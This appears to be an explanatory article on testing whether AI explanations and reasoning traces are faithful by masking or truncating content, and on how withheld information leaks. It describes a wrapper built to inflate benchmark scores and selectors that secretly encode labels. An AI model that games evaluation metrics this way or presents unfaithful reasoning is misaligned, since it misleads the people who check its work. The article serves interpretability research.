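# Testing the faithfulness of AI explanations by hiding or cutting text, and how withheld content leaks

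## What a withholding test measures and how it can go wrong

A language model can explain its answer by marking a few words of the input as important, giving a sentence of justification, or writing several pages of step-by-step working. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that process in a large neural network in a form they could check an explanation against, so they test explanations indirectly. They often withhold something, such as the words the explanation marks as important or the second half of the working, and see whether a model still reaches the same answer. Many of these tests take little compute and need no access to the model's internals, but they fail when the model can work out the withheld material from what is left.

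### Faithful, plausible and correct

Much of the field uses the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones whether or not they match what the accompanying classifier is doing. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about a court weighing a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it.

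The definitions imply two rules. People should not rate faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Tests should not score explanations against the right answers, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies and loses something, so a counterexample to any method is easy to find and not very informative.

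Correctness is a separate property, since a model can rely on exactly the steps it wrote down and still be wrong. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a line of reasoning valid when its steps are right and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct, across datasets and models. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini choose and explain moves in chess endgame puzzles, masked the direct mentions of the move, and had the same model guess the move from the position and the masked text. Its guess matched its original choice 38 to 40% of the time and the puzzle's solution only 6 to 9% of the time, so whatever helped it guess pointed to its original choice, whether or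 not that move was correct.

### Three kinds of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares three forms of explanation on one fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the United States. A *highlight* marks parts of the input or gives each word an importance score; here it might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A *free-text explanation* is a rationale in ordinary sentences. It can include facts that are not in the input, and a model may write it before, after or together with the answer. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

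The form of an explanation determines what an experimenter can remove. Highlighted words are part of the text given to the model, so deleting them changes the model's input. Removing an explanation written after the answer cannot change that answer, so experimenters usually show the explanation to a second model instead. A reasoning trace is in the model's context while it writes its answer, so an experimenter can cut the trace short and have the model answer immediately, which is called early answering.

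### The parts of a test

All these designs have four parts: what the experimenter withholds, what remains, who reads the remainder, and what the result is compared with. The *reader* is the model that reads the remainder and must answer. It may be the original model, a retrained copy or a different model. A *judge* is a reader other than the original model that is asked to predict, recover or grade something.

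| Explanation | Withheld | What remains | Usual reader | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | The highlighted words or pixels | The rest of the input | The original model, or one retrained on masked inputs | The result on the full input |
| Free text | The answer, wherever the explanation states it | The task and the rest of the explanation | A judge | The judge's guess from the task alone |
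| Reasoning trace | Everything after a chosen point | The question and the opening of the trace | The original model or a judge | The answer after the full trace |

In an invented example, a classifier reads the film review "I expected little from this film, but it was wonderful" and labels it positive with a probability of 0.97. A highlighting method marks "wonderful" as the decisive word. The experimenter blanks out that word and runs the classifier again. If the probability falls to 0.55, while blanking out "film" instead leaves it at 0.96, the highlight does well on the test because the word it marks affected the prediction more than "film" did.

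Suppose the probability stays at 0.93. The obvious reading is that the highlight is wrong and the classifier never depended on "wonderful". But the words that remain, "I expected little from this film, but it was", already promise praise. The classifier may have relied on "wonderful" when it had the word and fallen back on "but" when it did not, and a score of 0.93 fits either account. (A large drop would not be beyond doubt either. A sentence with a hole in it is an *out-of-distribution input*, unlike the text the classifier learned from, and its response to such a sentence may mean little.)

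Each choice of reader has its own problem. Testing the original model gives results about the right system, but that model may never have been trained on inputs with missing pieces. A copy retrained on such inputs is accustomed to the gaps, but it can learn to treat the gaps themselves as information. A judge plays no part in the original decision. To avoid circularity, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore uses an outside model to measure how far a trace determines the answer, but such a judge brings its own knowledge of the task.

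### Four routes by which withheld content leaks

*Leakage* occurs when the reader gets the withheld content from something the experimenter left in place. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used the word more narrowly, for explanations that simply restate the model's output. In the wider sense, content can leak by four routes.

- The shape of the mask, meaning the record of which parts are hidden, can carry the answer. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and the test greys out the object, the position of the grey patch gives the answer, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.
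- Surviving text can state the answer. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that a model may follow this line whatever has happened to the steps above it.
- The reader may still see context that contains the answer. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, left a teacher's answer key in the prompt, and the model gave the right answer to 998 of 1,000 problems before it had seen a word of the explanation.
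- The reader may be able to solve the task by itself. When Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, passed one model's reasoning to others, the stronger readers were already ahead on a knowledge-heavy multiple-choice test before they had received any of it.

Unlike the other routes, the reader's own ability can supply the answer even when the text contains no hint of it, so cleaning the text more thoroughly does not help. A *control condition*, the same test run without the explanation or reasoning trace, shows what the reader can do anyway. According to Garcia, a model must do clearly better with the reasoning than with the question alone before its robustness to damaged reasoning can show which steps matter.

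Leakage can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. In a deletion test, removing a good highlight should make accuracy collapse, so a mask that reveals the label keeps accuracy high and makes the highlight look worse than it is. When a judge has to recover the answer from an explanation, a leak makes an empty explanation look informative. In early answering, a leak makes the opening of a trace seem to contain the answer already, so the later steps look unnecessary. The direction of the error depends on the test's design, so no rule of thumb can correct a reported score.

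### Measuring a leak in bits

How much a mask or a leftover sentence gives away is a matter of degree, and the standard measure is *mutual information*. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before one has looked. For a quantity X with possible values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, since a single yes-or-no question settles the outcome. The mutual information between X and C is the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about C:

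I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X),

where H(C | X) is the uncertainty about C that remains, on average, once X is known.

If the object in the picture task is on the left in half the pictures and on the right in the other half, the label C has an entropy of one bit. If the grey patch always covers the object, its position M leaves no uncertainty about C, so I(M; C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, even though the object is completely hidden. If the patch falls on a random side, the mutual information is 0. If it falls on the object's side nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the patch carries about 0.53 bits, and someone who saw only the patch could name the correct side 90% of the time. More generally, mutual information sets an upper and a lower bound on the accuracy of the best possible classifier, and Rong and colleagues use this fact to reason about bits instead of test scores.

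A conditional version, I(X; C | Z), measures how much information X adds about C for someone who already knows Z. Imagine a collection of film reviews, half of them positive, in which the closing adjective and the clause before it each reveal the verdict. The adjective alone carries one bit about the verdict, but it adds nothing for a reader who has the clause, so withholding it from that reader removes no information. Jia and colleagues apply the same quantity to reasoning traces. They call a trace complete when I(prompt; answer | trace) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known. A trace fails this condition if a hint changes the answer but never appears in the trace.

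### Available, used by the reader, used by the model

Mutual information describes what an ideal reader could extract. It doesn't show that an actual reader extracts that information, or that the original model relied on it when it produced the answer. These are three separate claims, and researchers often use a withholding test that establishes one of them as evidence for another.

Earlier work on the internals of language models showed that a model can hold information without using it. Researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties from a model's internal vectors, and often took success as a sign that the model used the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the property from the final layer of the language model BERT and measuring how well it still predicted words. A probe could read a word's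 part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of directions at random left it at 90%. A probe could also tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common value, but removing that information did not make word prediction worse, so BERT was not using it at that point in the network. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use.

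Explanations in text need the same care. Jia and colleagues would call a trace sufficient if an outside reader can predict the answer from it. It is necessary only if changing it would change the model's answer, which has to be tested by intervening and can't be shown by reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues ran separate experiments for this reason. Leaving the key in the prompt showed that the answer was available to the tutor, and substituting a wrong key showed that the tutor's answers depended on the key. They had to keep the text of the written explanation fixed and remove the key to find out what the explanation itself conveyed.

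The reader can also rely on different words from those the original system used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, consider a two-stage system in which a selector picks out words and a predictor sees only those words. In their invented review, the writer praises a film about the history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it was so short. The selector could reach its verdict from the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which would lead the predictor to the same verdict. The predictor would then be using "disappointed", but that word doesn't reveal the basis for the selector's verdict.

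Using the original model as the reader narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, notes that a model restarted on an edited trace cannot tell that trace from one it wrote itself. This makes editing experiments possible, but it also means that they test how the model reads a text, which may differ from how it writes one. Garcia found such a difference. While generating a solution, models settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. But when given a finished solution with correct steps and a wrong last line, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly repeated the wrong line, while a model with 32 billion almost never did. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, accordingly treated each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness,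 not as proof that a trace is faithful.

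## Hiding parts of the input: occlusion, replacement values and deletion scores

The most direct withholding test hides part of the input and runs the original model again. Researchers either hide each part in turn to produce an explanation of which parts matter, or hide the parts that an existing explanation ranks highest to score that explanation. In both cases, something has to replace the hidden part, and the result depends on the replacement as well as on the model.

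### Occlusion and Shapley averaging

*Occlusion* began with image classifiers. In a method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, the experimenter records the classifier's probability for a class, covers a small square of the picture with a grey patch, runs the classifier again and notes the drop. The patch then moves on until it has covered every position, and the drops form a heat map. For an input x, a model output f and a patch p,

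importance(p) = f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the patch covers the ears, the ears get an importance of 0.60. A negative importance means the probability rose, so the covered region had counted against the class.

The size of the patch affects the map. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) tried several sizes on one picture. The map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large.

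Hiding one thing at a time also misses joint effects. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two words is present and 0 otherwise. When the text contains both words, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each an importance of 0, even though the output depends only on those two words. If the model instead outputs 1 only when both words are present, removing either one brings the output to 0, so each gets an importance of 1 and the two add up to twice the output.

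The *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing a joint payoff among players, handles both cases by averaging over many subsets. For feature i out of d features,

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S stay in place, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weights look complicated but have a simple meaning. Start with everything hidden, put the features back in a random order, and note how much the output changes when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. In both two-word examples each word gets 1/2.

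Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only one set S, which contains all the other features. The full Shapley average needs 2^d evaluations for d features, which is infeasible above roughly 20 features, so practitioners sample random orders instead.

Even the exact average gives only one number per feature, and adding up the numbers for a group of features may not give the effect of removing the whole group. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including occlusion, can match that effect for every group only if the model behaves linearly.

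Their experiment on a handwritten zero illustrates the problem. They compared occlusion with *integrated gradients*, a method that moves in small steps from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Removing pixels by occlusion's ranking had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients did. Occlusion was better at finding pixels that matter individually, but worse than integrated gradients at finding those that matter together.

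### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the order of removal

Researchers grade a highlight by hiding all the highlighted words at once. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines the two scores that much later work uses. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the answer it gave on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words.

- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r). A high value is good, since it means that the highlight took in the words the model needed.
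- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone). A low value is good, since it means that the highlighted words are enough to keep the model's confidence up.

Suppose a classifier labels "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" as negative with a probability of 0.96. The table gives invented probabilities for three possible highlights.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
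|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rude | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| rude | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| soup, waiter | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The first highlight does well on both scores, and the last does badly. "Rude" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive, because "cold" still supports the same verdict when "rude" is removed. A reader who looked only at comprehensiveness would rate "rude" almost as low as "soup, waiter".

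Many methods score every word instead of picking out a few. An experimenter can then remove words one by one, *most relevant first*, and plot the probability, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Removing words *least relevant first* should leave the probability high until only a few words remain. After k removals, the first curve gives the comprehensiveness of the top k words, and when k words are left, the second gives their sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words so that the result would not depend on one cut-off.

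They also scored random rankings as a baseline. On film reviews, the explanation method LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to many altered copies of a text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, about three times the random ranking's 0.058. On sufficiency, where lower is better, LIME scored 0.093 and the random ranking 0.330. Rankings from the classifier's attention weights were more plausible than LIME's, agreeing better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they were less faithful by this test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129.

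Deletion tests remain in use for current language models. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, replaces the highest-ranked words with blank space and measures the drop in accuracy and confidence.

### Why no replacement value is neutral

A neural network generally cannot process an input with a part missing, so the experimenter has to put something in its place. Ancona and colleagues point out that this *replacement value*, often called the baseline, is always itself a possible input. A black square may mean "nothing here" or a black object, and the network cannot distinguish the two. Ancona and colleagues called zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice. In their own digit images, the background had the value −1 and the pen strokes 1, so a pixel set to zero was mid-grey, matching neither.

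Other fillers have faults too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that average or zero values put grey or black dots into a picture, and that blurring removes fine detail but leaves the broad shapes. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but then that model needs checking too. Realistic content may also restore the hidden evidence. For example, a good language model asked to complete "The soup was ... and the waiter was rude" may well supply the hidden word, "cold".

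The replacement value also changes what an explanation measures. Sarpong and Commey give an example with the model f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1. Integrated gradients gives each input a credit of 1/2 when the reference point is (0, 0). When the reference point is (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference point. Both results are correct for their reference points, but reporting the credits without the reference point is misleading.

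Nobody knows how much each part of the input truly matters to a trained network, so it is hard to tell how much damage a poor filler does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. Designing only the data would not have been enough, because a network they trained on specially designed images reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects it was supposed to use. Their hand-built network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally, and the background, with colour value (20, 20, 20), does not matter.

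Zhang and colleagues then compared each method's heat map with the known answer, using a score that combines precision (how much of the credit falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how much of the relevant area gets credit). The pass mark was 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients both failed when the replacement value was black (0, 0, 0) and passed when it was the true background colour. The two shades are hard to tell apart by eye, and many applications use black by default. An ordinary photograph has no single background colour, so this fix is seldom available.

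Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up to test the deletion scores themselves. They built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them erratically, as trained networks often do. They then ranked explanation methods by deletion score and against the known answer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). For deletion, agreement was 0.61 in the first network and 0.47 in the second. For insertion, which adds pixels to an empty image in order of importance, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02. Unfamiliar inputs clearly made the scores less reliable, but agreement was only moderate even in the network that ignored them. These were small, hand-built vision networks, so the size of the effect may differ in large language models.

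### The out-of-distribution objection

Critics of out-of-distribution inputs usually argued that a model's confidence might drop because the inputs were strange, not because information was missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found this argument incomplete in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They wrote that, for one particular trained model, there is no doubt that the confidence dropped because the experimenter replaced some words. Asking how the model would have responded if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

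Their own objection concerns what people take an explanation to mean. People expect the importance of a word to reflect what the model learned about that word from data. Now suppose that someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and then explains its judgments by replacing each word with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every input has just one word, so every masked input is the same lone placeholder. The importance of any word is

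f(word) − f(mask token),

and the second term never had a right answer during this training. (BERT did meet the mask token in its earlier, general training, but not while learning to judge sentiment.) Its value depends largely on chance features of training, such as the random starting weights, and on settings that the designer chose for other reasons.

Suppose two training runs produce models that are equally accurate on real words and give "wonderful" the same positive probability, 0.98. If the first model happens to give the mask token 0.90, the importance of "wonderful" is 0.08. If the second gives the mask token 0.20, the importance is 0.78, almost ten times as high. The same argument applies to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since both depend on the model's response to masked text.

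Not all researchers accept this. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* replaces words in prompts with a mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. But a model may not have learned how to treat a masked sentence, even if the sentence looks neutral to a person.

Hase and colleagues also measured which replacement methods disturb a model least. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to classify sentiment and, as a separate task, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, ten times each with different random seeds. They then removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of the words by five methods and compared the remaining accuracy. They reasoned that a method that lowers accuracy less produces inputs closer to the training data.

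| Replacement method | What it does | Result without special training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Stops the model from attending to the hidden words | Among the two best |
| Mask token | Puts the placeholder in each gap | Among the two best |
| Slicing out | Deletes the words and closes the gap | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask for RoBERTa on sentiment |
| Zero vector | Sets the words' numerical representation to zero | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token for BERT on sentiment |
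| Marginalising | Averages over words that a language model suggests for the gap | Regularly more than 10 points below the best method |

Marginalising, the slowest and most elaborate of the five methods, did badly. However, accuracy is only an indirect measure of how familiar the altered input is to the model. A method can also keep accuracy high because the pattern of gaps reveals the label.

Their remedy, *counterfactual training*, includes masked inputs in training so that they are no longer unusual for the model. Each example appears twice in its training batch, once in full and once with most of its words hidden at random, both with the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

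The deletion scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best highlights had a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points for ordinary models and 47.8 for models with counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make the scores easier to push up, because more sets of words can be found whose removal sends an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. They warn against preferring the ordinary model for seeming easier to explain.

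The remedy works only for someone who can train the model and is willing to deploy the counterfactually trained version. An explanation of that version does not explain an ordinary model already in use. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that counterfactual training removes every influence of the random seed.

### Missingness bias and a cheap correction

Besides making predictions noisier, masking parts of an input can push them towards one class, an effect known as *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but predicted "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. An occlusion map for this classifier would wrongly show those regions as evidence of a tumour.

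The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on full and on masked inputs. If p(c) is the share of full inputs that it assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of masked inputs, then

bias = Σ q(c) log [q(c) / p(c)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are equal. If a model calls half of the full scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.53 bits. Because the measure compares only totals, errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave it at zero.

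Earlier remedies retrained the model or changed its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and adjust its output. Their method, MCal, takes the vector z of raw class scores and replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector. They fit both so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's own prediction on the full input. For a classifier with four classes this means 20 numbers, and fitting took at most five seconds in their timing runs. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions in which the procedure could get stuck. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input hidden, since the bias grows with that fraction.

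MCal consistently reduced the bias on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did, and did not lower accuracy on full inputs. The text experiments used the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Retraining left a bias of only 0.0007 on the brain scans but 0.17 on a set of medical exam questions. A single correction for all masking levels typically did worse than retraining, so some of MCal's advantage probably comes from using several corrections.

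These results suggest that much of the bias lies in how the model converts its internal evidence into class scores, where a simple linear adjustment can correct it. The evidence that MCal also improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, LIME and a Shapley-based method had better sufficiency scores after the correction. But MCal trains the model's output on masked inputs to agree with its output on full ones, which tends to improve sufficiency for any highlight, good or bad. It also tends to lower comprehensiveness, which Sridhar and colleagues call sensitivity. They treat a lower value as a gain in the model's robustness, but in a deletion test it would count against the explanation. MCal also needs the model's raw class scores, which some commercial providers do not release.

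### What a deletion score can establish

Deletion scores can be used to compare explanations of the same model if each test uses the same filler and hides the same number of words, with a random ranking as the control. If removing one method's top ten words lowers the probability more than removing another's, the first method has found words that together have a larger effect on how that model responds to masked text. The size of the score has no fixed meaning, because it also depends on redundant words and on how the model reacts to gaps.

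If a highlight was found by searching for a high score, that score is also not independent evidence that the model relies on the highlighted words when it reads the full text. Hase and colleagues found that a search that tried random highlights and kept the best-scoring one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons when each explanation was allowed about 1,000 model runs.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) put a wrapper around a film-review classifier. The wrapper uses a small detector to classify each text as a full review, a highlight on its own or a review with its highlight removed. It passes full reviews to the original classifier, but when the highlight is missing, it sets the confidence in the original label to zero. Comprehensiveness for highlights based on attention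 weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's accuracy measure on full reviews stayed at 92.4. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

No ordinary classifier contains such a wrapper. But the detector could work only because masked reviews are easy to recognise, and any model can respond to the same signs, even if nobody designed it to.

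## Masks and highlights that give away the label

Retraining a model on masked inputs gets it used to the gaps, but it can then learn to predict the label from the gaps themselves. Highlights have a similar weakness, because the choice of which words to highlight can signal an answer that the words themselves do not support.

### Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, the best-known test that retrains the classifier. The experimenter runs an explanation method on every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels in each, say the top half, with the average colour. The experimenter then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and tests it on the altered test images. If the method found the pixels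 that carry information about the class, the new classifier should do badly.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Hooker and colleagues checked whether it was necessary. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

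They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall while only useless features were being removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

On the new test, integrated gradients and two other popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking on any of three photograph collections, and usually did worse. Some methods that combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image did far better than random.

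Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the new classifier is not the one the method explained, and that accuracy may stay high if the remaining pixels repeat the information in the missing ones. Another problem is that the grey pixels show where the highlight was, and the new classifier is trained on many thousands of highlights paired with the correct labels. It can learn to predict the label from the highlight, which keeps accuracy high and may make a good method look worse than random.

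### Separating the mask from the picture

Rong and colleagues worked out how much the mask contributes. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the picture after the experimenter has filled in the highlighted pixels. The accuracy that a retrained classifier can reach depends on I(x′; C), the information that the filled picture carries about the label. One can add up what the picture and the mask reveal together in either order:

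I(C; x′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides are equal, and rearranging them gives

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator.

*Feature information* is what the filled picture adds about the label for someone who already knows the mask. *Mask information* is what the mask alone reveals about the label. The *mitigator* is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled picture. If the mask is plainly visible in the filled picture, knowing it separately adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

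Take the left-or-right picture task again, with both sides equally common. Suppose the highlight covers the object exactly and the background looks the same in either case. The terms, in bits, are as follows.

| Filling | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grey patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect repair, mask unrecoverable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

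With the grey patch, the retrained classifier can be right every time, so a flawless highlight gets the worst possible score. If the patch is instead repaired perfectly, the image shows an empty scene that looks the same for both labels. The mask still contains one bit of information, but the classifier has no access to it, so accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

Feature information can miss a real fault in a highlight, although Rong and colleagues treat it as the part of the outcome that a fair test should count. Suppose the object also casts a shadow that the highlight missed. After a perfect repair, the shadow still shows which side the object was on, so the outcome is 1 bit and the highlight deserves its poor score. But the feature information is 0, because the shadow adds nothing for someone who knows the mask.

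Real masks leaked a lot of information about the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. For one explanation method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. Another small network could identify the replaced pixels almost perfectly, so the mitigator was close to zero.

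### Repairing the gaps so that the mask disappears

A good highlight may have to follow the shape of the object, so its mask will often contain information about the class. Rong and colleagues therefore tried to hide the mask from the classifier. Their method, *noisy linear imputation*, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise exact averages.

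This changed the rankings of explanation methods considerably. With grey filling, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, which averages over noisy copies of the image, ranked last of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least relevant pixels were. Its masks were the ones that let a network predict the class with almost 80% accuracy. A leak explains both results because it keeps accuracy high in either order, which counts against a method when the most relevant pixels are removed first and in its favor when the least relevant are. With the new filling, the method ranked first in both orders.

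Across eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary and named the version without it *remove and debias*, or ROAD. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with retraining.

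A mask's shape still matters when the mask is hidden. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred importance maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring a map requires no access to the image or the model, so by the *data processing inequality* it cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, though some of the differences were small.

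Blurred maps tend to remove connected regions, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained classifiers reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was missing, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was missing. Both masks were independent of the model. A random control should therefore use masks shaped roughly like the highlights, or the comparison may favor smoother maps. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of smoothness with the scores.

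Averaging neighbours has no obvious equivalent for text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that Recursive ROAR, a variant of the test, leaks the correct label, and suggests that this leak makes its scores rise and fall as the test hides more words. The paper's remedy is to include masked text in the model's training.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) also use random masks. They briefly train a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input. When testing, they remove a random part of the highlight, within the same limit. With a 10% limit and a 100-word text, for example, each run can remove at most 10 words of a 30-word highlight. The training masks do not depend on the label, so the copy cannot learn to infer the label from them, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

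To check their score, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of randomness to a good explanation method, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did for images, time series and text.

### Selectors that signal the class

In ROAR, the leak appears when someone evaluates an explanation. It can also arise earlier, in systems that learn to explain their predictions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran. In these systems, a selector picks features and a predictor sees only those features, so they look like a faithful explanation by design.

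INVASE, a well-known system of this kind, trains both networks together to maximise the average of

log p(correct label | selected features) − λ × (number of selected features),

where λ sets the price of each feature. A related system, L2X, fixes the number of features in advance.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that this objective can reward a selector for encoding the label in its choice of features. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can do the classifying itself and keep feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2 and so on, whatever the values of those features. The predictor learns this code because it trains alongside the selector. No solution that needs more than one feature per input can score better, because the objective penalizes each extra feature.

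An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The choice of one pixel can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on these digits with a single pixel.

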